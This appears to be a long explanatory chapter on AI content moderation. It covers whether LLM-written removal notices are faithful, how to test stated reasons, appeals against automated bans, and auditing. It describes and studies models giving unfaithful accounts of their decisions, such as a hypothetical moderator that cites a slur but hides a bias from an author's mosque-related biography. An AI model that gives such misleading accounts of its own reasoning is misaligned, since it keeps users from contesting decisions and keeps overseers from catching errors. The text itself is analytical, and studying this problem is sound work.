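A platform that publishes its rules still has to tell each affected user how it applied them. Language models can write these explanations quickly, but fluent writing is no evidence that the stated reason produced the decision. To check whether it did, somebody has to change the post and run the model again. Readers are poor at judging this on their own. In one large experiment, more than half of the people who received a wrong suggestion with a reason attached made the wrong choice.

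### Four qualities of an explanation

An explanation can be good in some ways and bad in others, and different people are able to check each one.

| Quality | What it requires | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule | The explanation cites a rule that covers the post | Anyone with the post and the rules |
| Specific | It identifies what in this post broke the rule | The post's author |
| Faithful | It reports what actually produced the decision | Somebody who can rerun the system |
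| Answerable | It gives the user a point to dispute | The post's author |

Suppose the small network's prompt includes each author's biography, as Liu and colleagues' sample prompt does. A user whose biography mentions volunteering at a mosque wishes an old friend "Happy birthday to my favourite [slur]". The network removes the post and sends this notice:

> We removed your post because you called a friend an ethnic slur in a birthday message. Sentence 1 of our slur rule prohibits this. The exception in sentence 2 does not apply, because you were not quoting anyone.

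The notice cites the right rule and is specific to the post. An engineer then runs the post through the model again with small changes and gets these hypothetical results.

| | Biography mentions the mosque | Biography doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Post with the slur | Removed | Left up |
| Post with "person" instead of the slur | Left up | Left up |

The model removed the post only when the prompt contained both the slur and the mosque. The notice mentioned the slur but left out the mosque, which the author would most want to challenge. The author will probably reply that the friend doesn't mind the word, which answers the notice but doesn't address the real problem. The removal follows the letter of the rule, but it is unfair because the network leaves the same joke up for everybody else.

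Reading a notice more carefully won't reveal that its stated reasons are false. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, showed the same limit with invented records of decisions. In one, Brandes changed a dissenting vote to agreement. The false record passed all four automatic checks for completeness and consistency, and a reader would have needed some other record to find the change. In another, Brandes kept the reasons true but had the system misapply its rule. That record also passed, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would get a different result and catch the mistake. True reasons are therefore useful even when the decision is wrong, because readers can use them to find the error.

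### Where explanations come from

The simplest method is a template, where software attaches a stock sentence to each label, such as "This post broke our rule on hate speech." The sentence reports the label accurately but contains no details about the post.

A platform can also have a model write a justification after the decision. The model receives the post, the policy and the label, and produces text that fits all three. The justification can't have influenced the label, because the label already existed. If the model were given the opposite label for a borderline post, it could probably justify that label just as convincingly.

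When the model reasons before it gives a label, the reasoning can affect the label, so it is better evidence of the real reasons than a justification written afterwards. But it may still be incomplete. The biography stays in the prompt throughout, so it can bias the reasoning from the first sentence towards removal, or bias the final label, without the model mentioning it.

Users seldom see this reasoning anyway. They get a separate text written for the public, which may not keep every detail of the reasoning. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models explaining toxic posts often left out the expressions that made the posts harmful. A user cannot easily contest a notice that mentions "offensive language" without identifying the word.

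An explanation is more dependable when it records the calculation itself. In *Case as Judge*, for example, the explanation lists the past cases and their votes, although users may still dispute that those cases are similar to their own.

### How to test a stated reason

The usual test is to remove the feature that the explanation cites and see whether the decision changes. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the tester should run each version many times and calculate

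effect = P(removed | feature present) − P(removed | feature absent).

If the model removes the birthday post in 92 of 100 runs with the slur and in 4 of 100 without it, the slur clearly mattered. If it removes the post in 90 of 100 runs without the slur, either the slur made little difference or something else in the post was enough to get it removed. To distinguish these explanations, the tester also has to delete the other parts of the post that might have led to its removal, alone and together.

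The engineer in the example found the problem only by changing something the notice didn't mention. The list of things one could change is endless, and includes the author's name or dialect and the other posts in the batch. The test can therefore prove that an explanation is false or incomplete, but it can't prove that one is complete.

Meaningful edits are also hard to write. Replacing a slur with a neutral word is easy, but a sarcastic post may contain no insulting word to replace. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, give this difficulty as one reason to look for other tests.

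When a model writes its reasoning before the label, a tester can also check whether the label depends on that reasoning. The tester cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake, then lets the model continue to a label. If the label stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

### Do models stand by their own reasons?

Mothilal and colleagues instead tested whether models' explanations were consistent. They asked four open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, whether texts from five collections were toxic and why. They then showed each model its own reasons and asked whether any more were needed. The largest, Llama 70B, answered no for over 90% of the texts. Llama 8B answered no for about 40% to 60% of texts, but still added new reasons at least 80% of the time.

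The models did worse when Mothilal and colleagues asked about reasons one at a time. The researchers argue that any single reason for calling a text toxic should be enough, since one violation makes a text unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how firmly a model treated a single reason as enough, Llama 8B averaged 0.36, and no other model scored above 0.15 on any collection.

That standard is questionable for moderation. "It contains a slur" is not a sufficient reason to remove the post about the man on the bus, because the writer quotes the word to condemn it. Many violations combine features that are harmless separately, so a model that refuses to condemn a text for one of them may be reasoning well. The result for the complete lists is more troubling, at least for the smaller models. These models are now old. Consistency also isn't the same as faithfulness, since a model can defend a false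 reason every time it is asked.

More recently, in the Bluesky experiment, Majumdar and colleagues had models justify their labels for posts that Bluesky had already moderated and quote the parts of the policy that supported them. When the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 chose the same label, they also tended to cite the same rules. When they disagreed, each cited rules that supported its own label. For example, if Gemma labelled a post "rude" and Qwen considered it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it.

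Two researchers then judged which model's verdict had better support in the policy. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.25, and they preferred Gemma's support in 51% of the cases where the models disagreed. A long policy usually contains passages that support either side of a borderline case, so a real and relevant citation is weak evidence that the verdict is correct, and even weaker evidence that the model reached it because of the cited rule.

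Neither experiment removed the cited features to see whether the verdicts changed, so neither measured faithfulness directly. Reasoning may still be useful to a platform even if its faithfulness is doubtful. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares how people and models that reason step by step respond to the same moderation dilemmas, and suggests using the models' reasoning effort to pick out hard cases for human review. A platform can do this by measuring the length of the reasoning, without trusting its content.

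### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of explaining the decisions of software that identifies fake reviews, which were prose written by a language model and highlighted words. Participants rated the prose higher on all six measures, including satisfaction and ease of understanding. The differences ranged from 0.66 to 1.29 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. But none of the measures shows whether the reasons were true, so a platform that chose its notices by such ratings might favor explanations that are well written but made up.

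The rules a model cites also influence moderators. *Power Echoes* (2026) studied people moderating disputes between merchants and customers. The AI's suggestions reduced most of the moderators' biases towards the more powerful side. But the participants also found the rules it cited credible, and the study identifies this deference to cited authority as a new bias.

The best evidence on wrong explanations comes from an experiment with users who report illegal posts. The Digital Services Act requires such reports to give reasons, which is hard for people without legal training. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 450 people in Germany, each of whom saw a feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. They had to choose which provision of German criminal law an illegal post broke and explain their choice.

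A third of them worked alone. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Both groups with an assistant received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on the other. The misleading help favoured a provision that was closely related, overly broad or irrelevant. The table shows how often people in these two groups chose the correct provision.

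| Type of help | AI correct | AI wrong | Median time when AI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 3 min 24 s |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 3 min 56 s |

People who saw arguments on both sides were far more accurate than those who didn't when the help was misleading, especially if the wrong provision was legally close to the right one. When the help was correct, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

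Which design is better overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right a share *a* of the time, the expected accuracy is

0.867*a* + 0.460(1 − *a*) with one suggestion, and

0.820*a* + 0.740(1 − *a*) with arguments for and against.

A single suggestion and arguments on both sides work equally well when the assistant's accuracy, *a*, is about 0.86. If the measured percentages are accurate, a single suggestion works slightly better with an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and arguments on both sides work better with one that is right 70% of the time. Accuracy is most likely to fall below 86% on borderline posts, where models make most of their mistakes.

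The experiment can't show that the written reason misled people, because the single suggestion also came with a highlighted answer and no group saw a suggestion without a reason. The paper's abstract says that a single suggestion can make the reasons people write themselves worse. However, independent coders found no reliable difference in the quality of those reasons between people who had a single suggestion, arguments on both sides or no assistant. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, most people in both groups with an assistant chose a severe penalty such as removal.

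How an explanation is written may matter as much as whether one is given. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies of fact-checking found that smooth summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. In the paper's own experiment, the explanations quoted relevant passages of the evidence and described how each one affected the verdict. People who read them relied on wrong advice no more than people who had no explanation. The paper warns that selective quotations could still be very persuasive.

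A removal notice usually resembles the single suggestion, giving the platform's conclusion and only the reasons for it. The platform could also include the strongest argument against removal. For the post about the man on the bus, the notice might add that the network considered the exception for quotation and rejected it because it found no sign that the author disapproved. The author could then point to the last sentence of the post. Nobody has shown that this works for removal notices, but it would make them easier to answer and reveal the model's mistake to the author, who has the most reason to look for it.

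### What users get now

A model's explanations should be compared with the reasons platforms already give. The fullest public source of these is the European Commission's Transparency Database, where platforms submit their statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act. The entries omit the posts and can be less detailed than the notices users receive, but they are still good evidence of how much effort platforms put into explaining their decisions.

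Brandes had a language model code 25 entries from 25 platforms, then checked its work. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading 24 had none. The one entry that gave an explanation on both readings concerned a browser extension that requested two permissions it didn't use. Another had only the French word for "empty" in the field for facts. The sample is tiny, and 23 of the entries date from a single day.

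Much larger studies have found similar results. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion entries that eight large social networks filed in the database in 2024. When the database was new, the networks gave the catch-all reason that content was "outside the scope of the service" in an average of 42.7% of cases. About a year later, the average was 41.0%. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn left every optional field blank.

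The database's design may be partly responsible. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that its categories overlap. A catch-all category for other violations of a platform's terms includes subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, but the specific categories cover some of the same content. Any content that a platform prohibits in its terms violates those terms, so the platform can accurately choose the catch-all even when a specific category applies.

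Some entries are probably false as well as vague. In one day, TikTok filed more than 12,000 entries that recorded videos as moderated before they were published. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found contradictions about automation in 630 million entries from the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, even though their transparency reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it often acted almost instantly.

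A language model could easily write something more specific than most of this. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair Meta's Oversight Board, list better explanations for users as a possible benefit of Meta's new systems. They also warn about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce.

A false but specific reason can be worse for a user than a stock phrase. Someone who reads "This post violated our guidelines" at least knows that the platform hasn't explained its decision. The user who wrote the birthday post thinks the reason is clear and so argues the wrong point in the appeal.

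### Don't people make up their reasons too?

Defenders of language models can reply that critics hold models to a standard no human moderator has met. A reviewer with a few seconds for each post may react to its tone and look for a suitable rule afterwards. If asked why, the reviewer may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision.

Courts have long had to deal with reasons that officials think of after making a decision. As Brandes explains, American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones, partly so that the people affected don't have to keep responding to changing reasons. The European Union's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a defect whether or not the decision was lawful in substance. These rules bind public bodies, not social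 networks, but they show that reasons can be useful even when nobody can know what the person who gave them was thinking, because the agency has to defend the ground it stated and can't switch to another if that one fails.

A platform could commit itself in the same way. If the network gives the slur as its only reason for removing the birthday post, it should also remove the same joke from accounts whose biographies don't mention a mosque, or else restore the post. Users could then challenge a notice without access to the model, by pointing to similar posts that stayed up.

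The comparison with people is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect account of a model's inner workings, but a much weaker excuse for not testing the model. A human reviewer will remember a post they have already seen, whereas an engineer can run the post through the model a hundred times with the biography and a hundred times without it.

The network could test a sample of its notices this way every week and have a person review any decision whose stated reason fails. It could also limit the information given to the model. For the birthday post, removing the biography from the prompt would help more than a better notice, although the model would lose whatever legitimate context biographies provide in other cases.

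## Can a person get a fair appeal against a decision made by a model?

The person who wrote the birthday post can appeal, but the appeal will probably fail if the same model reads the same post and biography under the same prompt. A second decision can correct the first only if the reviewer, the evidence or the instructions change. Platforms do reverse many decisions when users complain. Instagram restored more than a third of the posts that people in the European Union complained about in the first half of 2025. But in 2026, users of Meta's platforms described appeals that ended within minutes with no sign that a person had reviewed them. An independent European dispute body saw the disputed material in fewer than three in ten of the cases it decided.

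### What makes an appeal effective?

Suppose the bus post had lacked its last sentence, so that only the replies showed that its author was condemning the slur. The network's model reads the post alone and removes it. To get the post restored, the author needs a way to explain this and a reviewer who can read the replies. A form with only a button, like the TikTok form that creators described to Fiesler, gives the reviewer no more information than the first moderator had.

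The reviewer also needs the power to restore the post and cancel any penalty that came with it, and has to judge the post by the published rule. If that rule allows quoted slurs but the network's prompt leaves out the exception, a reviewer who checks the decision against the prompt, whether human or model, will uphold the removal. The appeal has to be decided while the post still matters. A business may lose its customers in a week, and a call to attend a protest is useless once the protest is over.

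Several of these conditions appear in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a 2026 decision in the Oversight Board's first case about a permanent account ban. The Board upheld the ban because the account had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, but it also set out principles for appeals. Users should be able to give written reasons, and should still be able to see the rule and its exceptions after losing the account. Platforms could offer tags such as "it's satire" so that users can show which exception they are claiming. The Board considers an appeal ineffective if it uses "the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs". These principles are only guidance, because the case was a pilot and the Board made no formal recommendations.

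### When the second decision repeats the first

Two moderators have correlated errors if they tend to be wrong about the same posts. Suppose a platform makes 50,000 wrongful removals and 10% of the people affected appeal. The number of posts restored is

restored = *N* × *a* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of wrongful removals, *a* is the share that users appeal, and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer corrects.

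| Reviewer | Appeals | Restored | Still down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 80% of the errors | 5,000 | 4,000 | 46,000 |
| A model that repeats its error nine times in ten | 5,000 | 500 | 49,500 |

The first reviewer restores eight times as many posts as the second, but more than 90% of the wrongly removed posts stay down with either reviewer because most people never appeal. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 45,000 of them down.

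In this example, the model would restore 4,000 posts only if 80% of the people affected appealed. A platform might argue that an instant, automated appeal attracts more people, but it would have to attract far more to reach that rate.

How often a real model repeats its error depends on the kind of error. On a borderline post, a rerun can come out differently by chance. If a model removes a post in 60% of runs, a rerun will restore it 40% of the time, whatever the author wrote in the appeal. That reversal rate would look respectable in the statistics, even though chance decided the appeals. If the error comes from a missing exception or a misread dialect, the model will make it again nearly every time, so rerunning the model helps least with systematic errors.

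Using a different model for the appeal helps if it doesn't share the first model's weaknesses, and the platform has to test whether it does. Human reviewers can also make correlated errors. Two reviewers with the same training may both misread a dialect, and a reviewer who sees the first verdict may defer to it.

### The account bans of 2026

In March 2026, Meta flagged Camille Hanson and her husband's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. The couple used the accounts for their English-teaching business, which had nearly a million followers. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin, who relays the case from the New York Times, describes the rejection as automated.

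Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's accounts after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. In another case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it once more.

*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a later case from Toronto, drawing on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. In September, Jasmine Ault lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. Within minutes of appealing, Ault learned the case was closed and no further appeal was possible. Only chatbots replied, and they couldn't help. Meta's explanation was that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

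Meta told the New York Times that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, specifies that these were older AI tools. If Meta is right, the five bans are not evidence against its new language models. But Meta's reply doesn't explain why the appeals failed to correct the bans.

In March, Meta listed "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" on its policy pages among the tasks that its experts would keep. In its announcement, Meta said more loosely that people would continue to "play a key role" in such appeals. A platform could arguably meet the looser commitment by having people design the process and check a sample of its results, while the stricter one requires a person to decide each case, at least at the last stage.

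Meta banned the Hansons' accounts in the same month it made this promise, so their appeal may have been too early to test it. Ault's appeal came six months later. It is hard to see how a person could have properly reviewed a 20-year-old account within minutes, although someone may have glanced at a single post. The news reports don't establish who or what made the decision, and Meta didn't directly answer The Canadian Press's questions.

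More than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review of appeals, and more than 500 people complained to the BBC in 2025 about bans on Facebook and Instagram, according to a report carried by MyJoyOnline. The Oversight Board received over 750 public comments on its account case, many from people whose appeals Meta had denied within moments. Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, and still got no useful help.

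These numbers don't show how common wrongful bans are, because the people who complain are self-selected, some may have broken the rules, and the group behind the petition offers an account recovery service. The complaints are better evidence about the appeal procedure, since unconnected people describe the same unexplained and almost instant refusals.

Some users get help much faster. On 17 October 2026, Meta wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, but its organisers waited several more hours for access (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Meta blamed network security software, not a language model. The same month, Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction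 on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

The journalist in the Oversight Board's case got a review because she knew people who worked at Meta. Meta can evidently provide quick human review, but these users got it through publicity, a court or personal contacts, and most people have none of these.

### How often do appeals succeed?

Platforms operating in the European Union publish figures on complaints. The table shows some from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) for the first half of 2025, before Meta's main switch to language models. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concern earlier decisions.

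| What Instagram removed | Number removed | Share that users complained about | Share of complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 6.8 million | 4% | 22% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 1.7 million | 21% | 59% |
| Hateful conduct | 1.4 million | 15% | 16% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 0.4 million | 14% | 52% |
| All posts and comments | 14.3 million | 10% | 37% |
| Accounts | 43.7 million | 27% | 39% |

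The share of Instagram's removals that were wrong could be far from 37%, the share of complaints that succeeded, because some users are more likely to complain than others. A spammer with thousands of disposable posts, for example, has less reason to complain than a photographer who has lost a picture. Even if every successful complaint corrected a mistake and every rejected one deserved to fail, the complaint figures alone would show only that between about 4% and 93% of all removals were wrong. The low figure assumes that nobody who stayed silent had a good case, and the high figure assumes that everybody who stayed silent did.

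Meta estimates that about one removal in ten is a mistake. The estimate is global and dates from later in 2025, but if it held for Instagram in the EU, about 1.4 million of these removals were wrong. Complaints restored 560,000 posts, so they corrected at most about 40% of the errors. That leaves most of the errors in place, though the share corrected is far higher than in the invented example above, probably because people are more likely to complain when they have done nothing wrong.

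A reversal rate also depends on the reviewer. It equals

*wc* + (1 − *w*)*m*,

where *w* is the share of appealed removals that were wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *m* is the share of correct removals that the reviewer reverses by mistake. Suppose that 35% of appealed removals are wrong and that a reviewer corrects 80% of them, while mistakenly restoring 3% of the posts that should stay down. The reversal rate is 30%. If a model that corrects only 10% of the errors takes over, the rate drops to about 5%. The platform could present this as proof that its first decisions had improved, when in fact only its appeals had got worse.

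Differences between languages are just as hard to interpret. Instagram later restored 6.1% of the Spanish content that its software had acted on, and 22.1% of the Danish content. The software may make more mistakes in Danish, but Danish users may also complain more often, or reviewers of Danish content may be more willing to reverse a decision. Meta itself says that not every restoration corrects an error, and that some errors are never reversed.

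The median complaint to Facebook or Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide. That is a good waiting time, but it doesn't show how much attention each case received.

### Going outside the company

A user in the EU who loses an internal complaint can take the dispute to a certified outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest and is free for users. It asks the platform for the disputed material, and its staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform doesn't send the material within 30 days, the centre can make a default decision in the user's favour.

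In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the material | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the material | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

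The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the material. Including default decisions would raise this to 88%, but those were made without examining the posts, so they don't show whether the platform was right.

Account bans produced the most disputes and the worst results. The centre received over 4,600 eligible disputes about bans on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the biography from the user's profile. Across all platforms, the centre examined fewer than 150 bans and overturned about 35% of them. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher or lower, since platforms may have been more likely to send evidence in cases they expected to win.

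The centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Someone like Rodney, whose account was hijacked and who was accused of child exploitation, therefore probably couldn't appeal there, even though few false accusations do more harm.

Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions don't bind the platforms. A Czech photographer who disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025 got the picture back in March 2026. But three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 cases about hateful posts that platforms had left up, and the centre knew of only a handful in which the platform had carried out its decision.

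Outcomes also depend heavily on who complains and who reviews. In the first half of 2025, Instagram removed content in about 8% of cases where a user complained that it had wrongly been left up. The Appeals Centre overturned 71% of the similar Instagram decisions it examined. The centre's reviewers may be stricter, but many of its cases also came from organisations that had picked clear examples of hate speech.

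Outside bodies handle a tiny share of disputes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. In the same six months, Instagram alone received more than 13 million complaints from people in the EU about removed posts and closed accounts.

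Meta must obey the Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts, so the Board has more power over each case than the European bodies do. But the Board chooses which cases it hears, and its current rules don't let people appeal account bans. Some cases end in what *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* calls a summary decision, which means that Meta looked at the case again after the Board selected it and reversed its own decision.

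The commitments Meta gave the European Commission in November 2026 deal mostly with access. The Brussels Times reports that Meta has four months to make it easier for people in the EU to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the changes superficial and lists unjustified account bans among the problems they leave unsolved. Making appeals easier to file will help more people appeal, but it won't improve how those appeals are reviewed.

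### What models could do for people who appeal

Before anybody decides the case, a language model can tell the person who wrote the bus post which rule the network applied, ask whether they were quoting somebody, and collect the replies that show what they meant. Meta's support assistant already does a little of this. It is meant to explain why a post came down, show the options for appeal and track what happens next, and it typically answers in under five seconds. An immediate answer to "Which rule did I break?", which Ault never got, is valuable even if the decision takes a day.

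A model could also keep appeals from being rejected for lack of information by asking for missing details while the user fills in the form. Appeals Centre Europe turned away nearly half of its disputes, some because they were outside its scope and others because the user hadn't supplied enough detail.

A model can translate or shorten a thread for the reviewer. Kath and colleagues describe models that support human reviewers by summarising video transcripts and long comment threads and drafting explanations based on the policy. But an omission from a summary can determine the outcome. If the summary reads "the user posted an ethnic slur" and omits that the user was quoting a stranger, the reviewer will probably uphold the removal. The reviewer therefore needs to see the original post and the user's own words next to the summary.

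A model may be most useful for finding similar cases after an appeal succeeds. Suppose that 20,000 of the 50,000 wrongful removals in the earlier example happened because the prompt had no exception for quoted slurs. After one successful appeal, staff add the exception and have the model recheck everything removed under the slur rule. If it now recognises 70% of the 20,000 posts as quotations, it restores 14,000, most of them by people who never appealed. That is more than three times as many as the good reviewer restored by hearing appeals one at a time.

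The recheck would also restore some real insults, so staff should examine a sample before putting everything back. The recheck also depends on somebody finding the cause of the mistake.

### Should a model decide the appeal itself?

The strongest practical reason to let a model decide appeals is their number. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 11.9 million complaints about closed Instagram accounts, the work would take about 990,000 hours, or roughly 1,100 people working full time for the half-year. Meta's moderation workforce for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 by August, according to Drecksler (2026). Human review of every complaint would therefore be expensive but possible for a company of Meta's size. Many of the complaints probably come from the operators of fake accounts, and software could screen those out. A small network with two volunteer moderators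 may be unable to offer appeals unless they are automated.

A model can also be a fresh reviewer when it didn't make the first decision. Meta's reply about the five banned accounts supports this. If the new models are more accurate than the older tools, Meta could use them to re-examine the older tools' bans, including those that nobody appealed. This argument no longer holds once the new models also make the first decisions.

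A model that decides an appeal may repeat the original error or be misled by a user's persuasive false story, and nobody has to answer for the decision if it refuses the appeal. European law already rules out fully automated decisions on complaints to larger platforms. The Oversight Board, which is more flexible, wants platforms to use advances in AI to make reviews more accurate, but to give priority to human review in borderline cases, especially when somebody could lose an account over a single alleged violation.

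Adding a person doesn't help if that person merely approves what the model recommends. When the model recommends upholding a wrongful removal, the reviewer has to reject its advice, which people often fail to do. If the model recommended upholding all 5,000 wrongful removals, and reviewers rejected wrong advice as often as the participants in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, they would restore 2,300 of the posts when they saw a single suggestion and 3,700 when they saw arguments on both sides. Those participants were ordinary users, so professional reviewers might do better, though they might do worse when they have to hurry.

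A platform can guard against reviewers simply deferring to the model by having them read the post and the objection, and record a provisional view, before they see the model's recommendation. It can also add test cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers agree with the model 99.9% of the time and miss most of these errors, the model is in effect deciding the appeals.

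A platform could also let the model grant appeals but not refuse them. The model would restore clear mistakes at once and pass everything else to a person. In the earlier example, even the weak model would restore 500 posts immediately, and a reviewer who corrected 80% of the remaining 4,500 errors would restore another 3,600. The total of 4,100 is slightly more than the reviewer would restore alone, and the reviewer would have fewer cases to read. If the platform used a different model that detected half of the errors, the total would be 4,500.

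This works best for ordinary posts, which the platform can take down again if the model restores them by mistake. It is riskier for accounts closed for fraud, because a scammer who persuades the model to reopen one can start stealing again within minutes. A person needs to review those appeals, so honest owners will have to wait. The platform can make the wait less harmful by keeping the account's contents and letting the owner download them. If it deletes everything before a person has looked at the case, as Meta told Hanson it would do after refusing the appeal, it can't undo a mistake.

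## What must be published so that outsiders can check an AI moderator?

Even a user who wins an appeal learns about only one decision. To check how a moderator treats all users, outsiders need to see the policy given to the model, the dates the policy changed, the model's error rate in each language, and a random sample of decisions that people outside the company have judged. In 2026 the largest platforms in the European Union began publishing error rates in a common format, but they calculate those rates themselves, and the law doesn't require them to publish their prompts.

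### From one notice to the whole system

Suppose the network restores the post about the man on the bus and admits to its author that the model overlooked the exception for quotations. The author still can't tell how many people the same mistake affected, whether it is more common in Arabic, or when it began. Collecting notices from many users wouldn't answer these questions, because the people who share them are mostly those who feel wronged, and removal notices don't cover abuse that the model left up.

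An outsider would first need the policy exactly as the model receives it, to compare it with the public rules. The platform should also identify each version of the model and prompt, with the date it went live, so that outsiders can match a jump in removals with a change in the system. Kath and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which scores from Google's Perspective tool shifted so much over time that the ranking of the models being compared changed.

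The platform would also have to publish how often it flags innocent posts and how often it misses violations, for each rule and language, and how many decisions it reverses. Other breakdowns may matter too. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, asks whether models will enforce rules equally in comments, usernames and audio, and against accounts with large followings.

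Finally, people outside the company should judge a random sample of decisions. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) explain that if the model, the appeal reviewers and the company's own auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the audit will find few errors and few appeals will succeed, so the published figures will look excellent. All three authors work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical.

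### Was it the policy, the prompt or the model?

Suppose an AI moderator wrongly removes a post that quotes a slur. If the public rule has no exception for quoted slurs, the policy writers are responsible. If the rule has the exception but the prompt doesn't, whoever wrote the prompt is responsible. If both include it, the model may have ignored it, or the prompt may have stated it unclearly. Palla and colleagues point out that when policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's supplier are all involved, it is very hard to work out what each contributed.

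An engineer can narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time. Suppose the network shortens its prompt in the same week that its supplier updates the model, and wrongful removals jump. The engineer takes 1,000 posts that quote slurs to condemn them and runs them through all four combinations of old and new prompt with old and new model, with these invented results.

| | Old model | New model |
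|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 5% wrongly removed | 7% wrongly removed |
| Short prompt | 8% wrongly removed | 40% wrongly removed |

Neither the model update nor the shortened prompt did much harm alone. The supplier can therefore argue that its update worked with the full prompt, and the prompt's author can argue that the short version worked with the old model. The network is still responsible to its users because it deployed the two together, but it needs these results to know what to fix.

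The engineer can run this test only if the network has kept the old prompt and can still use the old model. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy" that would preserve the prompts, as version control does for code. Staff could also log the inputs, the parts of the policy that the prompt referred to, and the outputs. An auditor could use the log to see which prompt changes coincided with changes in the results, but not how the model reached a verdict.

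It is hard to decide which edits need an entry, because documenting every one is a lot of work, but even a punctuation change can alter verdicts. Software could save every version automatically, with staff writing a reason only when an edit changes more than, say, 0.5% of the verdicts on a fixed set of test posts. An entry might read: "14 April, 18:20. Deleted sentence 2 of the slur rule. Reason: users were disguising insults as quotations. Verdicts changed: 240 of 5,000." Outsiders could then see why the bus post came down the next morning.

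### Estimating wrongful removals from a sample

Suppose a larger platform removed 1 million posts last year. An auditor draws 400 of them at random and has three independent people judge each one under the published rules, without seeing the model's explanation. By majority vote, they find that 40 of the removals were wrong. The estimated share of wrongful removals, *w*, is 10%, and its 95% margin of error is

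1.96 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400) ≈ 0.029,

where *n* is the number of posts in the sample. The true share is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, or roughly 71,000 to 129,000 posts. Halving the margin would take four times as many posts. The platform's size makes almost no difference, so a sample of 400 would work about as well for 100 million removals.

An auditor can learn little about moderation in less common languages from a single sample. If 2% of the removals were in Danish, a sample of 400 would include about eight Danish posts. Drawing 400 removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 9,600 posts, which a large platform could easily provide.

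Agarwal and colleagues warn that the simple formula also works badly when errors are rare. If only four of the 400 removals were wrong, it would give a range of about 0% to 2%, while a more exact method gives 0.3% to 2.5%.

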